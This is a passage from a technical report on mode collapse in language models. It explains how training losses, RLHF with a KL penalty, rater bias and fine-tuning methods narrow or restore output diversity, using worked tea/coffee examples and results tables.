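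### Changing the training loss

Because temperature is a poor remedy, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, propose changing the training instead. They use versions of precision and recall that compare whole distributions. Precision is the share of a model's texts that are plausible under a reference distribution, such as human stories, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model's texts cover. Nonsense can raise a model's entropy, but it doesn't raise recall because it covers none of the reference distribution.

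Lowering the temperature usually raised precision and reduced recall. Raising it increased recall a little at best, and beyond some point recall fell too, because the extra probability went to texts that nobody would write. In programming problems, an estimated 90% of the probability typically belongs to fewer than 0.1% of the tokens in the vocabulary, so nearly all the tokens that a high temperature promotes are wrong.

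They therefore altered log loss to favour recall. One version multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token raised to the power −0.4. In the 95/5 kettle model, this gives each "coffee" example a weight of 3.3 and each "tea" example a weight of 1.02, so the model learns more from the answers it underrates. But training with the new loss no longer makes the model match the human shares. On data with a 70/30 split, it settles at about 65/35, the same as applying a temperature of 1.4 to the human shares. An older method called GOLD does the opposite, weighting tokens by the square root of their probability, and settles at about 84/16.

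The results on stories by Olmo-1B, a small open model, mostly follow this pattern:

| Training loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| GOLD | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Extra weight on unlikely tokens | 54.2% | 11.9% |
| No training on tokens already above a threshold | 81.3% | 12.6% |

The last method raised recall and barely lowered precision. On two larger models it raised recall much more, from 8.1% to 19.0% and from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell by 17 and 26 percentage points. Verine and colleagues also found that training was less stable with the new losses than with log loss. On some tasks, a model trained for recall and then sampled at a lower temperature had better recall than an ordinary model at the same precision. It may therefore be easier to train a model to cover more and then lower the temperature than to use temperature alone to recover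 what the model never learned to cover.

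## How post-training narrows the distribution

Temperature and truncation can only adjust the probabilities that training has produced, and an assistant's probabilities are often very sharp already. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a post that helped popularise the term "mode collapse" for language models, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

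When given the question "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 wrote nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to this question. Many tokens in this reply had a probability above 99%, while davinci's replies varied widely. Other odd questions, such as whether AIs are real, produced almost the same template from text-davinci-002.

The replies also returned to the template after janus edited them. janus inserted a sentence saying that some people believe in bugs only because they mistake shadows for substance, and let the model continue. The next words fitted the new sentence, but the reply ended exactly as before, by leaving the matter to the individual. Some larger changes broke the pattern, and one reply concluded that bugs are probably real. janus found no similar pattern in the base model, even at low temperatures.

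Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the replies became incoherent, but they still followed the template until the first nonsense token. As in the previous section, the high temperature shifted probability to the tail of unlikely tokens before it produced other sensible replies. More recently, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reported score gaps of more than 14 nats on some prompts that call for an even choice. A gap of 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to one, which a temperature of 2 would reduce only to about 1,100 to one.

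### The correction about human feedback

janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training raises the predicted reward. The original title of the post named RLHF as the cause. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction. OpenAI had instead trained the model to imitate highly rated responses.

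A follow-up post in March 2023 disputed that RLHF is especially to blame. In some of the same tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, the strong preference for one "random" number disappeared. Across a few prompts, the base, imitation-trained and RLHF models showed no consistent order of entropy.

These tests covered only the next token, so they can miss collapse over a whole text. janus's post also includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano about a model that OpenAI researchers trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment while he worked there. Whatever opening they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party. Such a model could have many options for each word even though its stories all lead to the same event.

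Imitation can narrow a model's distribution without reinforcement learning. Suppose 100 completions of the kettle sentence split 70/30 between "tea" and "coffee", and raters give top marks to 60% of the "tea" completions and 20% of the "coffee" ones. If developers train only on the top-rated completions, the data contain 42 "tea" completions and 6 "coffee" ones, a split of 87.5/12.5. A model that minimises log loss on these data reproduces that split.

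### What a reward and a penalty produce together

In RLHF, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old model, which helps keep the text coherent:

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence here is the average extra surprise when the old model, rather than the new one, predicts text drawn from the new model. β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

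Suppose the old model splits 70/30, and "tea" earns a reward of 0.1 while "coffee" earns 0. If the new model gives "tea" a probability of p, the quantity to maximise is

0.1p − β × [p ln(p/0.7) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.3)]

At the maximum its slope is zero:

0.1 − β × [ln(p/0.7) − ln((1 − p)/0.3)] = 0

Solving for the odds of "tea" gives

p/(1 − p) = (0.7/0.3) × exp(0.1/β)

The same rule holds for any number of answers. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

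With β = 0.05, a fairly small preference among raters removes most of the "coffee" answers. The multiplier for "tea" is e² = 7.39, which raises its odds from 2.33 to 17.2. The 70/30 split becomes 94.5/5.5, almost the same as the sharp 95/5 model used throughout this report.

| New probability of "tea" | Average reward | Penalty at β = 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.070 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 94.5% | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.085 |
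| 100% | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.082 |

Dropping "coffee" altogether would add only 0.018 to the penalty for departing from the old model, but would make log loss on the human answers infinite. The penalty is averaged over samples from the new model, while log loss is averaged over answers from people. The penalty is therefore severe when the new model writes text that the old model would hardly ever write, but mild when it stops writing text that the old model often wrote.

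The reward can also be higher for the less common answer. If "coffee" had the advantage of 0.1 instead, the split would move from 70/30 to 24/76, and the entropy would fall only slightly.

### Why the penalty doesn't preserve variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to argue that the correct solution to the training problem often lacks variety. The formula divides reward differences by β in the exponent, so a small β turns them into enormous differences in probability. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

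One might hope to fix this by reversing the KL divergence, so that the old model supplies the draws and the penalty falls on answers the new model has dropped. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the formula. Each old probability is now multiplied by β/(Λ − reward), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the kettle sentence, the two formulas give these probabilities for "tea":

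| β | Usual penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 99.998% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 100%, to more than 40 decimal places | 99.7% |

The reversed penalty is gentler, but it still removes nearly all the "coffee" answers when β is small.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that the usual penalty "prevents mode collapse", but proves only that every answer keeps a probability above zero. At β = 0.001, "coffee" keeps a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the model will in practice never produce it. Developers often leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers. As *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes, training then favours putting all the probability on the response with the highest reward.

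If "tea" and "coffee" earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged for any positive β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a fault, because a correct answer that was rare in the old model stays rare. It would be an advantage for matching human shares, because a model that already had the right shares would keep them.

In practice, training may not preserve the shares even then. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for both. They tried a range of β values and repeated the runs. All but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing only one number, usually "1", which the original model already favoured.

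A weak penalty probably explains part of this. If both drinks earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.001, moving from a 70/30 split to "tea" every time lowers the penalised reward by only 0.0004. Random drift during training can easily outweigh that. Once the model stops drawing "coffee", it stops getting any reward for it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty "merely opposes".

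The formula can also be used to calculate a correction. At β = 0.05, an extra reward of 0.05 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.042 for "coffee" would make the two drinks equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus of this kind to every answer above a quality threshold. With the bonus, many runs on the number task produced "1" and "2" about equally often. On open-ended requests, the model gave more distinct kinds of answer than after standard training, but its answers were still closer in meaning, on average, than the original model's. The method is also designed to give good answers equal shares, so it would move the kettle model away from 70/30.

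### Raters who favour familiar text

So far the reward for "tea" has been an arbitrary number. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that ratings are systematically tilted towards whatever the old model already finds likely. They call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Their model of a rating is

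reward = true quality + α × ln(old probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

If α equals β, training squares the old probabilities. If "tea" and "coffee" are equally good and started at 70/30, their odds become 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect, but here the change is built into the model. Typicality bias sharpens every context where several answers tie on quality, whereas a taste for tea affects only sentences about drinks.

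Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

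The tendency seems real, but this test can't show that all of it is bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect good judgement. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, so one can't simply insert them into the formula with the β from a real training run.

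*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove a bias that raters share. It also reports that some models are more varied than the target on some datasets, so collapse isn't universal.

Ratings can't account for all the narrowing in any case. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using the average distance in meaning. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (the stage that the first section called instruction tuning) and 10.8% after preference training. More than half of the variety had gone before the preference stage began. (The paper's main proposal is a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities.)

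### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

A more detailed comparison comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has released copies from every stage of training. Three lines of descent start from the same base model with 7 billion parameters:

- **Think** learns from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. Preference training and reinforcement learning follow.
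- **Instruct** goes through the same three types of training, but its examples come from more sources and leave out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt and measured variety as the average distance in meaning between them, excluding the reasoning that precedes Think's answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

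| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Of the two main lines, Think lost little diversity in preference training, perhaps because it had little left, while Instruct lost much more. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early drop in diversity to its two teachers, whose responses resemble each other. Because supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, a model trained on a narrow set of responses should learn to produce a narrow set.

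Comparing Think with Instruct isn't a clean test of this explanation, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the version of Think that had just lost 62%, not from the base model. Instruct's −38% is therefore a partial recovery, which might come from the broader data or simply from retraining a collapsed model on different data.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves variety either. Some of the variety may have survived because training changed the model so little. RL-Zero's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was between 50% and 61% depending on the version, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Many of the 15 tasks, such as story writing, also had nothing to do with the rewards. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct alone removed 37% of the base model's variety. None of Olmo 3's reinforcement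 learning used a KL penalty, so these results don't test the formula with β above zero.

On story prompts, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The rise may partly reflect repetition in the base model's stories, since Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. Someone who counted only distinct words and phrases would have concluded that post-training increased variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of next tokens and of whole outputs differently.

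Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They made the Think models answer directly, which cut accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on harder geometry problems. On most tasks, answering directly restored none of the variety that training had removed.

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Losing variety can be an improvement. Suppose a base model gives the same correct answer 8 times out of 16 and a different wrong answer each of the other 8 times. After post-training, it gives the correct answer all 16 times. Its answers no longer vary, but only because it has stopped giving wrong ones.

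To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all the responses and again among only the correct ones, on six tasks where a program can check the answer. If training had removed only errors, the second figure would stay level. The share of the fall that remained among correct responses depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of the fall that is narrowing among correct responses |
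|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57% to 64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The HumanEval figure may be too low, because distances in meaning can miss structural similarities in code. A comparison of program structure showed that Think's correct solutions were built alike.

The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many responses and take the most common one. On GSM8K, this vote raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. Think was already far more accurate, so it had less to gain, but its 16 answers also provided little more information than one. Voting made every model do worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. When the most common answer is wrong, concentrating on it makes the error more frequent.

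This separation requires a way to mark answers correct, which stories and questions of value don't have. Think lost 78% of its variety on a collection of conversations about contested topics, but the distances can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones. A judge model preferred the stories of both final models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so much of the variety lost in stories may have been bad writing.

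Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the fall in diversity more favourably. They attribute most of it to the removal of irrelevant and unhelpful text, and to longer responses that combine what several base-model responses would have said separately. An assistant that always answers "tea, though some people make coffee" gives the same response every time, but every reader learns about both drinks. The repeated reply about bugs is a similar case, though it tells the reader little. Combining answers can't help when the output has to be a single choice, such as a story's ending or a simulated customer's order.

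### How many ways forward remain

The probabilities themselves also show the narrowing. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, define the branching factor as

e^(average entropy per token)

which is the effective number of equally likely next tokens. On the kettle sentence it is 1.84 for people and 1.22 for the 95/5 model.

The branching factor of Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, was about 12 in the base version and 1.2 in the assistant version. Over ten tokens, that amounts to about 60 billion effective continuations for the base model and six for the assistant. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

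A branching factor of 12 corresponds to an entropy of 2.5 nats per token, and one of 1.2 to 0.18 nats. Assistants can write useful text at 0.18 nats per token, unlike the base model that Cao and colleagues tested.

The tenfold difference depends on the sampling settings, a temperature of 1 and top-p with p = 0.9. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, with worked examples in the prompt, the two versions had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28. Low temperature and a restrictive task narrowed the base model's distribution almost as much as post-training did.

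A low branching factor also explains why sampling settings matter less for assistants. Switching from a temperature of 0.6 with top-p to plain sampling at temperature 1 lowered the base model's accuracy on these questions from 78.0% to 63.5%, but lowered the assistant's only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

In most of Yang and Holtzman's tests, the branching factor fell as the text got longer, even for base models. Cao and colleagues instead found that the entropy of base models rose as the models generated more text. The results probably differ because Yang and Holtzman used top-p sampling, which removes many of the rare tokens that derail a text.

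Yang and Holtzman suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contains. To test this, they let the Llama-3-70B base model write most of each response, but a smaller assistant model supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. These insertions came mostly near the beginning, and the branching factor then fell faster than when the base model wrote alone. So an opening such as "Sure" may make much of what follows predictable. The experiment shows that such paths exist in the base model, but not that steering accounts for all of the narrowing. The losses in Olmo 3 suggest that the narrowing also depends on the training examples.

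### What comes from the objective and what comes from the data

If developers only fine-tuned a model on kettle sentences from 100 ordinary people, log loss would favour a 70/30 split. Narrowing at this stage therefore has to come mainly from which responses developers choose, such as those of two similar teachers or only the most highly rated. A model can also narrow by memorising if it sees a single response to each prompt many times, even if the responses as a whole are varied.

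Reward training can narrow a model even when the ratings are fair. If "tea" is slightly better than another continuation, the objective turns that into a large difference in frequency. If the two are equally good, the objective does little to prevent drift towards one of them. Better raters can't fix either problem, because both come from maximising average reward with a weak penalty or none.

The amount of sharpening from typicality bias depends on the ratio α/β. The raters' bias determines α, and the developers choose β. With α = 0.05 and β = 1, a 70/30 split would become 71/29. With the same ratings, a β of 0.01 would raise the old probabilities to the sixth power, giving 99.4/0.6 after renormalizing.

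## Training a model to reproduce a target spread

Log loss trains a model to match its training data, so fine-tuning on a narrow set of responses narrows the range of its outputs. Fine-tuning on many people's varied answers should therefore bring the model's probability for each answer closer to the share of people who give it.

### Several human answers for each context

Groot and colleagues tried this on the Provo passages. They kept about a fifth of the passages for testing, so no test context came from a passage they had trained on.

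Ordinary training computes the loss only on the writer's next word. For GPT-2, they instead averaged the loss over all the words people had guessed, about 40 answers per context, weighting each word by its share of the answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, they kept the ordinary loss and turned each person's answer into a separate training example. If 28 people wrote "tea" and 12 wrote "coffee", the kettle sentence would appear 40 times in the training data. With either method, the loss for that sentence is lowest when the model gives "tea" a probability of 70% and "coffee" 30%.

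The table gives the average total variation distance (TVD) from people on the test passages:

| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| On the writer's next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| On the most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| On all the human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human answers, compared with each other | 0.443 | 0.443 |

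Most of the gain came from learning which word people favour. Training on the most common answer alone gave about 80% of Mistral's improvement and 90% of GPT-2's. The less common answers still helped Mistral noticeably, which makes sense because it repeated itself before training. Mistral's real shortfall is again larger than its gap to the human control, because a perfect model would score below the control's 0.443.

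Collecting the data requires asking many people about every training context, but GPT-2 did about as well with 16 answers per context as with all 40.

This training may also make a model less accurate. Groot and colleagues rewrote 55 factual questions as unfinished sentences, such as one about the first country to invade Poland in the Second World War, and sampled 40 answers to each. Mistral's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 13% after training on all the human answers. However, it also fell to 23% after training on only the writer's next word, which gives one answer per context. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on these passages rather than from the variety of the answers. Groot and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

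### How often two answers coincide

Skobelev, Fithian and Han ran a much larger test of the same idea in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. On the kettle sentence, it is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

for people and

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

for the sharp model. The ratio of the two, R, is 0.905/0.58 = 1.56. When R is above 1, the model repeats itself more than people do, and when R is below 1, it is more varied than people. One divided by the collision probability gives an effective number of equally likely answers, here 1.72 for people and 1.10 for the model.

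A model can have an R of 1 without matching people. The model from earlier that reverses the shares, giving 30% to "tea" and 70% to "coffee", has the same collision probability as people, 0.58, so its R is 1.

The implication does hold in the other direction. A model whose probabilities are close enough to the human shares must have nearly the right collision probability, because

|model's collision probability − people's collision probability| ≤ √KL

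where KL is the KL divergence from people to the model. The proof looks at pairs of answers. The probability of any event, such as the two answers being the same, can differ between two distributions by at most their TVD. By Pinsker's inequality, the TVD is at most √(KL/2). Two independent answers have twice the KL divergence of one, so the twos cancel.

For the sharp kettle model, the gap is 0.325 and the bound is √0.32 = 0.57, so the bound is fairly loose. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.05 requires a KL divergence below 0.0025 nats, which on this sentence means giving "tea" a probability between about 67% and 73%. The guarantee disappears for long texts, because KL divergence adds up over tokens and the bound rules out nothing once the total reaches 1 nat.

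Still, if training brings the log loss on human answers close enough to its minimum, the KL divergence is close to zero, and the bound then ensures that the model's answers are about as varied as the human ones. Mode collapse therefore isn't an unavoidable result of supervised fine-tuning, though the bound doesn't give the amount of data needed to avoid it.

Training on too little data can worsen the match. Suppose two copies of a model learn from different small samples, and one ends up giving "tea" 50% while the other gives it 90%. Their average is the correct 70%, but their collision probabilities are 0.50 and 0.82, which average 0.66, above the correct 0.58. Random errors therefore make models more repetitive on average. Systematic errors can make them too repetitive or too varied. For example, a model that starts at 50/50 is too varied until it learns that people prefer tea. Skobelev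 and colleagues checked this reasoning by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. In one language, the models were too varied with the least data and mostly too repetitive with more.

### Surveys and computer programs

For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned four assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters on real answers from two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the World Values Survey. Each prompt describes a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then gives a question with lettered options. The researchers read the model's probability for each letter and compared R across thousands of combinations of a question and a demographic group.

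They repeated the experiment with CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote to solve contest problems. Two long programs are almost never identical, so this version measures how similar programs are on average. It counts the edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's, ignoring comments and variable names.

| Model | Median R on the surveys, before | After | Median R on programs, before | After |
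|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.05 to 2.42 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 to 1.10 | 0.99 to 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 to 2.02 | 1.00 to 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 to 2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Before fine-tuning, three of the models varied far too little on the surveys, and both Qwen models varied too much on the programs. Fine-tuning moved the median R values towards 1, and about 3,000 survey answers were enough to bring every survey median within 10% of 1. With fewer examples, Qwen3.5-2B initially got worse, and its R on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to as much as 2.22.

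Qwen3.5-2B is also a real example of a model with the right variety but the wrong answers. Before any fine-tuning, its R on that survey was almost perfect, but no model had a median TVD below 0.318 on any survey. After training on all the data, the median TVDs were between 0.06 and 0.11, which is much better evidence of a match than R alone.

Those figures include people whose answers were in the training data. Measured against respondents held out of both training and validation, the median TVDs fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Some of these groups had only five respondents, so part of the remaining distance is sampling error. The questions were the same in training and testing, so the experiment shows that a model can learn how a population answers a given set of questions, but not that it can predict the answers to new questions.

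The program results are weaker. They exclude any program that Python can't parse, which at first was 86.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's output, and they don't show whether the programs work.

### Learning to match on new questions

A model that must handle new questions needs to learn how to spread its probability correctly in general. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, trained models on some of them and kept the rest for testing. Some tasks consist of one person's opinions or preferences, and others consist of interchangeable texts, such as poems in one format, or random draws from a known distribution.

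Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by several answers from the same source in random order. Training minimises log loss on the answers only. For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it minimises the loss by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones. For instance, after someone has given several conservative answers to a survey, the probabilities for their next answer should shift. Training makes one pass through the data, which limits memorisation.

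Sorensen and colleagues applied it to base models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on seven datasets from sources outside the training set. They measured distance from the target distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is 0 for identical distributions. In 21 comparisons with the original base models, the trained model was closer to the target in 10, about equal in 10 and further away in 1. The average divergence was 0.069 for the trained models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the companies' own instruction-tuned versions.

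The base models were already much closer to the target spread than the assistants, and the further gain was modest. It was largest for drawing coloured balls from an urn, where Gemma's divergence fell from 0.071 to 0.021. On opinion questions from many countries, Gemma's divergence fell only from 0.094 to 0.077, and Qwen's didn't improve.

These scores compare only the probabilities of valid answers, so they also don't reflect how much more probability the trained models put on valid answers overall. The base models assigned about 50% of their probability to valid answers, and the trained models assigned over 90%. In 22 tasks where a program could check validity, the trained models, given only a description of the task, produced an average of 37 different valid answers in 100 attempts. The base models produced 6, mostly because they wrote invalid answers, and the instruction-tuned models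 produced 12, mostly because they repeated themselves. With three examples in the prompt, the base models nearly matched the trained models.

When Sorensen and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models, the average divergence was again 0.069, so the narrowing from post-training seems largely reversible. The result did depend on the training data. When they kept the format but trained on questions with a single right answer, the divergence was 0.111, worse than with no training, while an equally small sample of the varied tasks gave 0.086.

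The drawback is that the trained models do only about as well as base models on general tests, and generally worse than the instruction-tuned versions. They also often ignore precise instructions, such as "answer in five words".

### Stating a distribution and drawing from it

To match the spread of human answers, a model must correctly estimate what share of people give each answer and then sample answers in those proportions. A model can get the proportions right and still sample incorrectly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. For most of the distributions they tested, the model correctly named the distribution's type and parameters but didn't sample from it.

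One way around this is to have the model write down the distribution and a program sample from it. If an assistant writes that people would say "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, the program can pick between them at those rates, even if the assistant itself would answer "tea" 95% of the time. Verbalized sampling, the prompt that Zhang and colleagues propose, asks the model for several responses, typically five, each with a probability.

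Their explanation assumes that an assistant gives the most typical response to any request. If someone asks for a joke about coffee, the assistant gives the most typical joke, but if they ask for a set of jokes with probabilities, it gives the most typical set, which should be closer to the range of jokes in the pretraining text.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. When Tulu 3 wrote poems after its preference training, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, while a direct request kept a quarter. Some of the benefit comes from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at an average of 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling had a clearer lead over the list for poems and stories.

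*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage for verbalized sampling over simply asking a model for all the answers it can think of. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Other pairs of prompts differed by less, with some favoring the plain request and others favoring verbalized sampling.

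Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence on whether models give answers in the right proportions. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, and the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from each state's frequency in a large collection of web text. This doesn't show that they match the states people would name if asked. A more direct test used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. Models played the person being persuaded, and verbalized sampling brought the distribution of their donations closer to the real one. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 739 of these conversations, though its language was still more complex than people's.

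The method depends on the probabilities the model writes. Arabi and colleagues found that their small model's written probabilities were as wrong as its draws, with a median TVD of 0.71 from the target. The model could name a distribution but not work out the probability of each outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more variety and lost less quality, so the two results may differ mainly because of model size.

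### A reward that depends on the other answers

Arabi and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to change the model's own probabilities. They started from GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A single coin flip can't be scored as correct, because the goal is for heads to come up at the right rate. If every response instead gets the same score, based on how well the whole group matches the target spread, then every response is exactly average and the model learns nothing.

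Their solution scores each response by

2 × (target share of its answer − share of the other responses with the same answer)

Suppose the prompt asks for "tea" 70% of the time and the model answers "tea" 95% of the time. In a typical group, a "tea" response scores 2 × (0.70 − 0.95) = −0.5 and a "coffee" response scores 2 × (0.30 − 0.05) = +0.5, so "coffee" becomes more likely. Once the model reaches 70/30, both scores average zero. An ordinary preference reward sharpens the distribution because it stays the same however common the preferred answer becomes. Arabi and colleagues prove that, on average, their score moves the model in the direction that most reduces the sum of squared differences between its probabilities and the target probabilities. Subtracting the group's average score adds a slight pull towards repetition, which shrinks as the group grows.

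The training set had 80 targets, such as biased coins with different odds. The test set had 100 targets from five types of distribution that weren't in the training data. The error below is the median total variation distance (TVD) after subtracting what a perfect sampler would get by chance. MMLU tests general knowledge and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | Error on new types | MMLU | IFEval |
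|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Log loss on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward based on the group | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The reward removed only about a third of the error on new types of distribution. The coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time still landed heads 4.1% of the time. Log loss had a lower error than the reward on types seen in training but with new parameters (0.094 against 0.161), but it damaged the model's other abilities.

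Results on opinions were stronger. After training on urn draws and on stated answer shares from many countries, the model had 61% to 72% less error on an unseen task about which books different groups prefer. On the training tasks, error also fell by 56% to 69% when the test prompts omitted the shares and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country. Training lowered this version's MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points. All these opinion questions had at most six possible answers, and nobody has yet shown that the reward works for free text.

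### Keeping the variety of the base model

Developers could try to preserve variety during post-training instead of restoring it afterwards. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by separating what a response is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, they put short labels before each passage, such as its topic, location and the people in it, so the model learns to predict labels as well as text. During supervised fine-tuning, the training responses also have labels, but they mostly leave the labels out of the loss. The model learns to write like an assistant for any given label, while its probabilities for the labels stay close to those from pretraining.

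When someone asks for a story, the model first draws labels and then writes a story to fit them. In one example, it drew Baghdad as the location and Mir Hussein as a character. For the kettle sentence, a label for the drink could keep its 70/30 split even if all the fine-tuning examples were about tea.

Springer and colleagues measured the variety of stories by the entropy of features such as setting and genre. In models with 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the labels, so the labels closed about 85% of the gap between the first two. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests were almost the same with the labels (62.3%) and without them (62.4%).

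The labels have to be present during pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added them only during the fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model, the entropy was 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't apply the method to an existing model without more pretraining. Springer and colleagues also tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning, so its effect may not survive the preference training and reinforcement learning that usually follow. And because the method aims to match the variety of the pretraining text, it would preserve any mismatch between that text and the people someone wants to represent.

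### Comparing data needs, new questions and costs

| Method | Human answers needed for each question? | Works on new questions? | Cost to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
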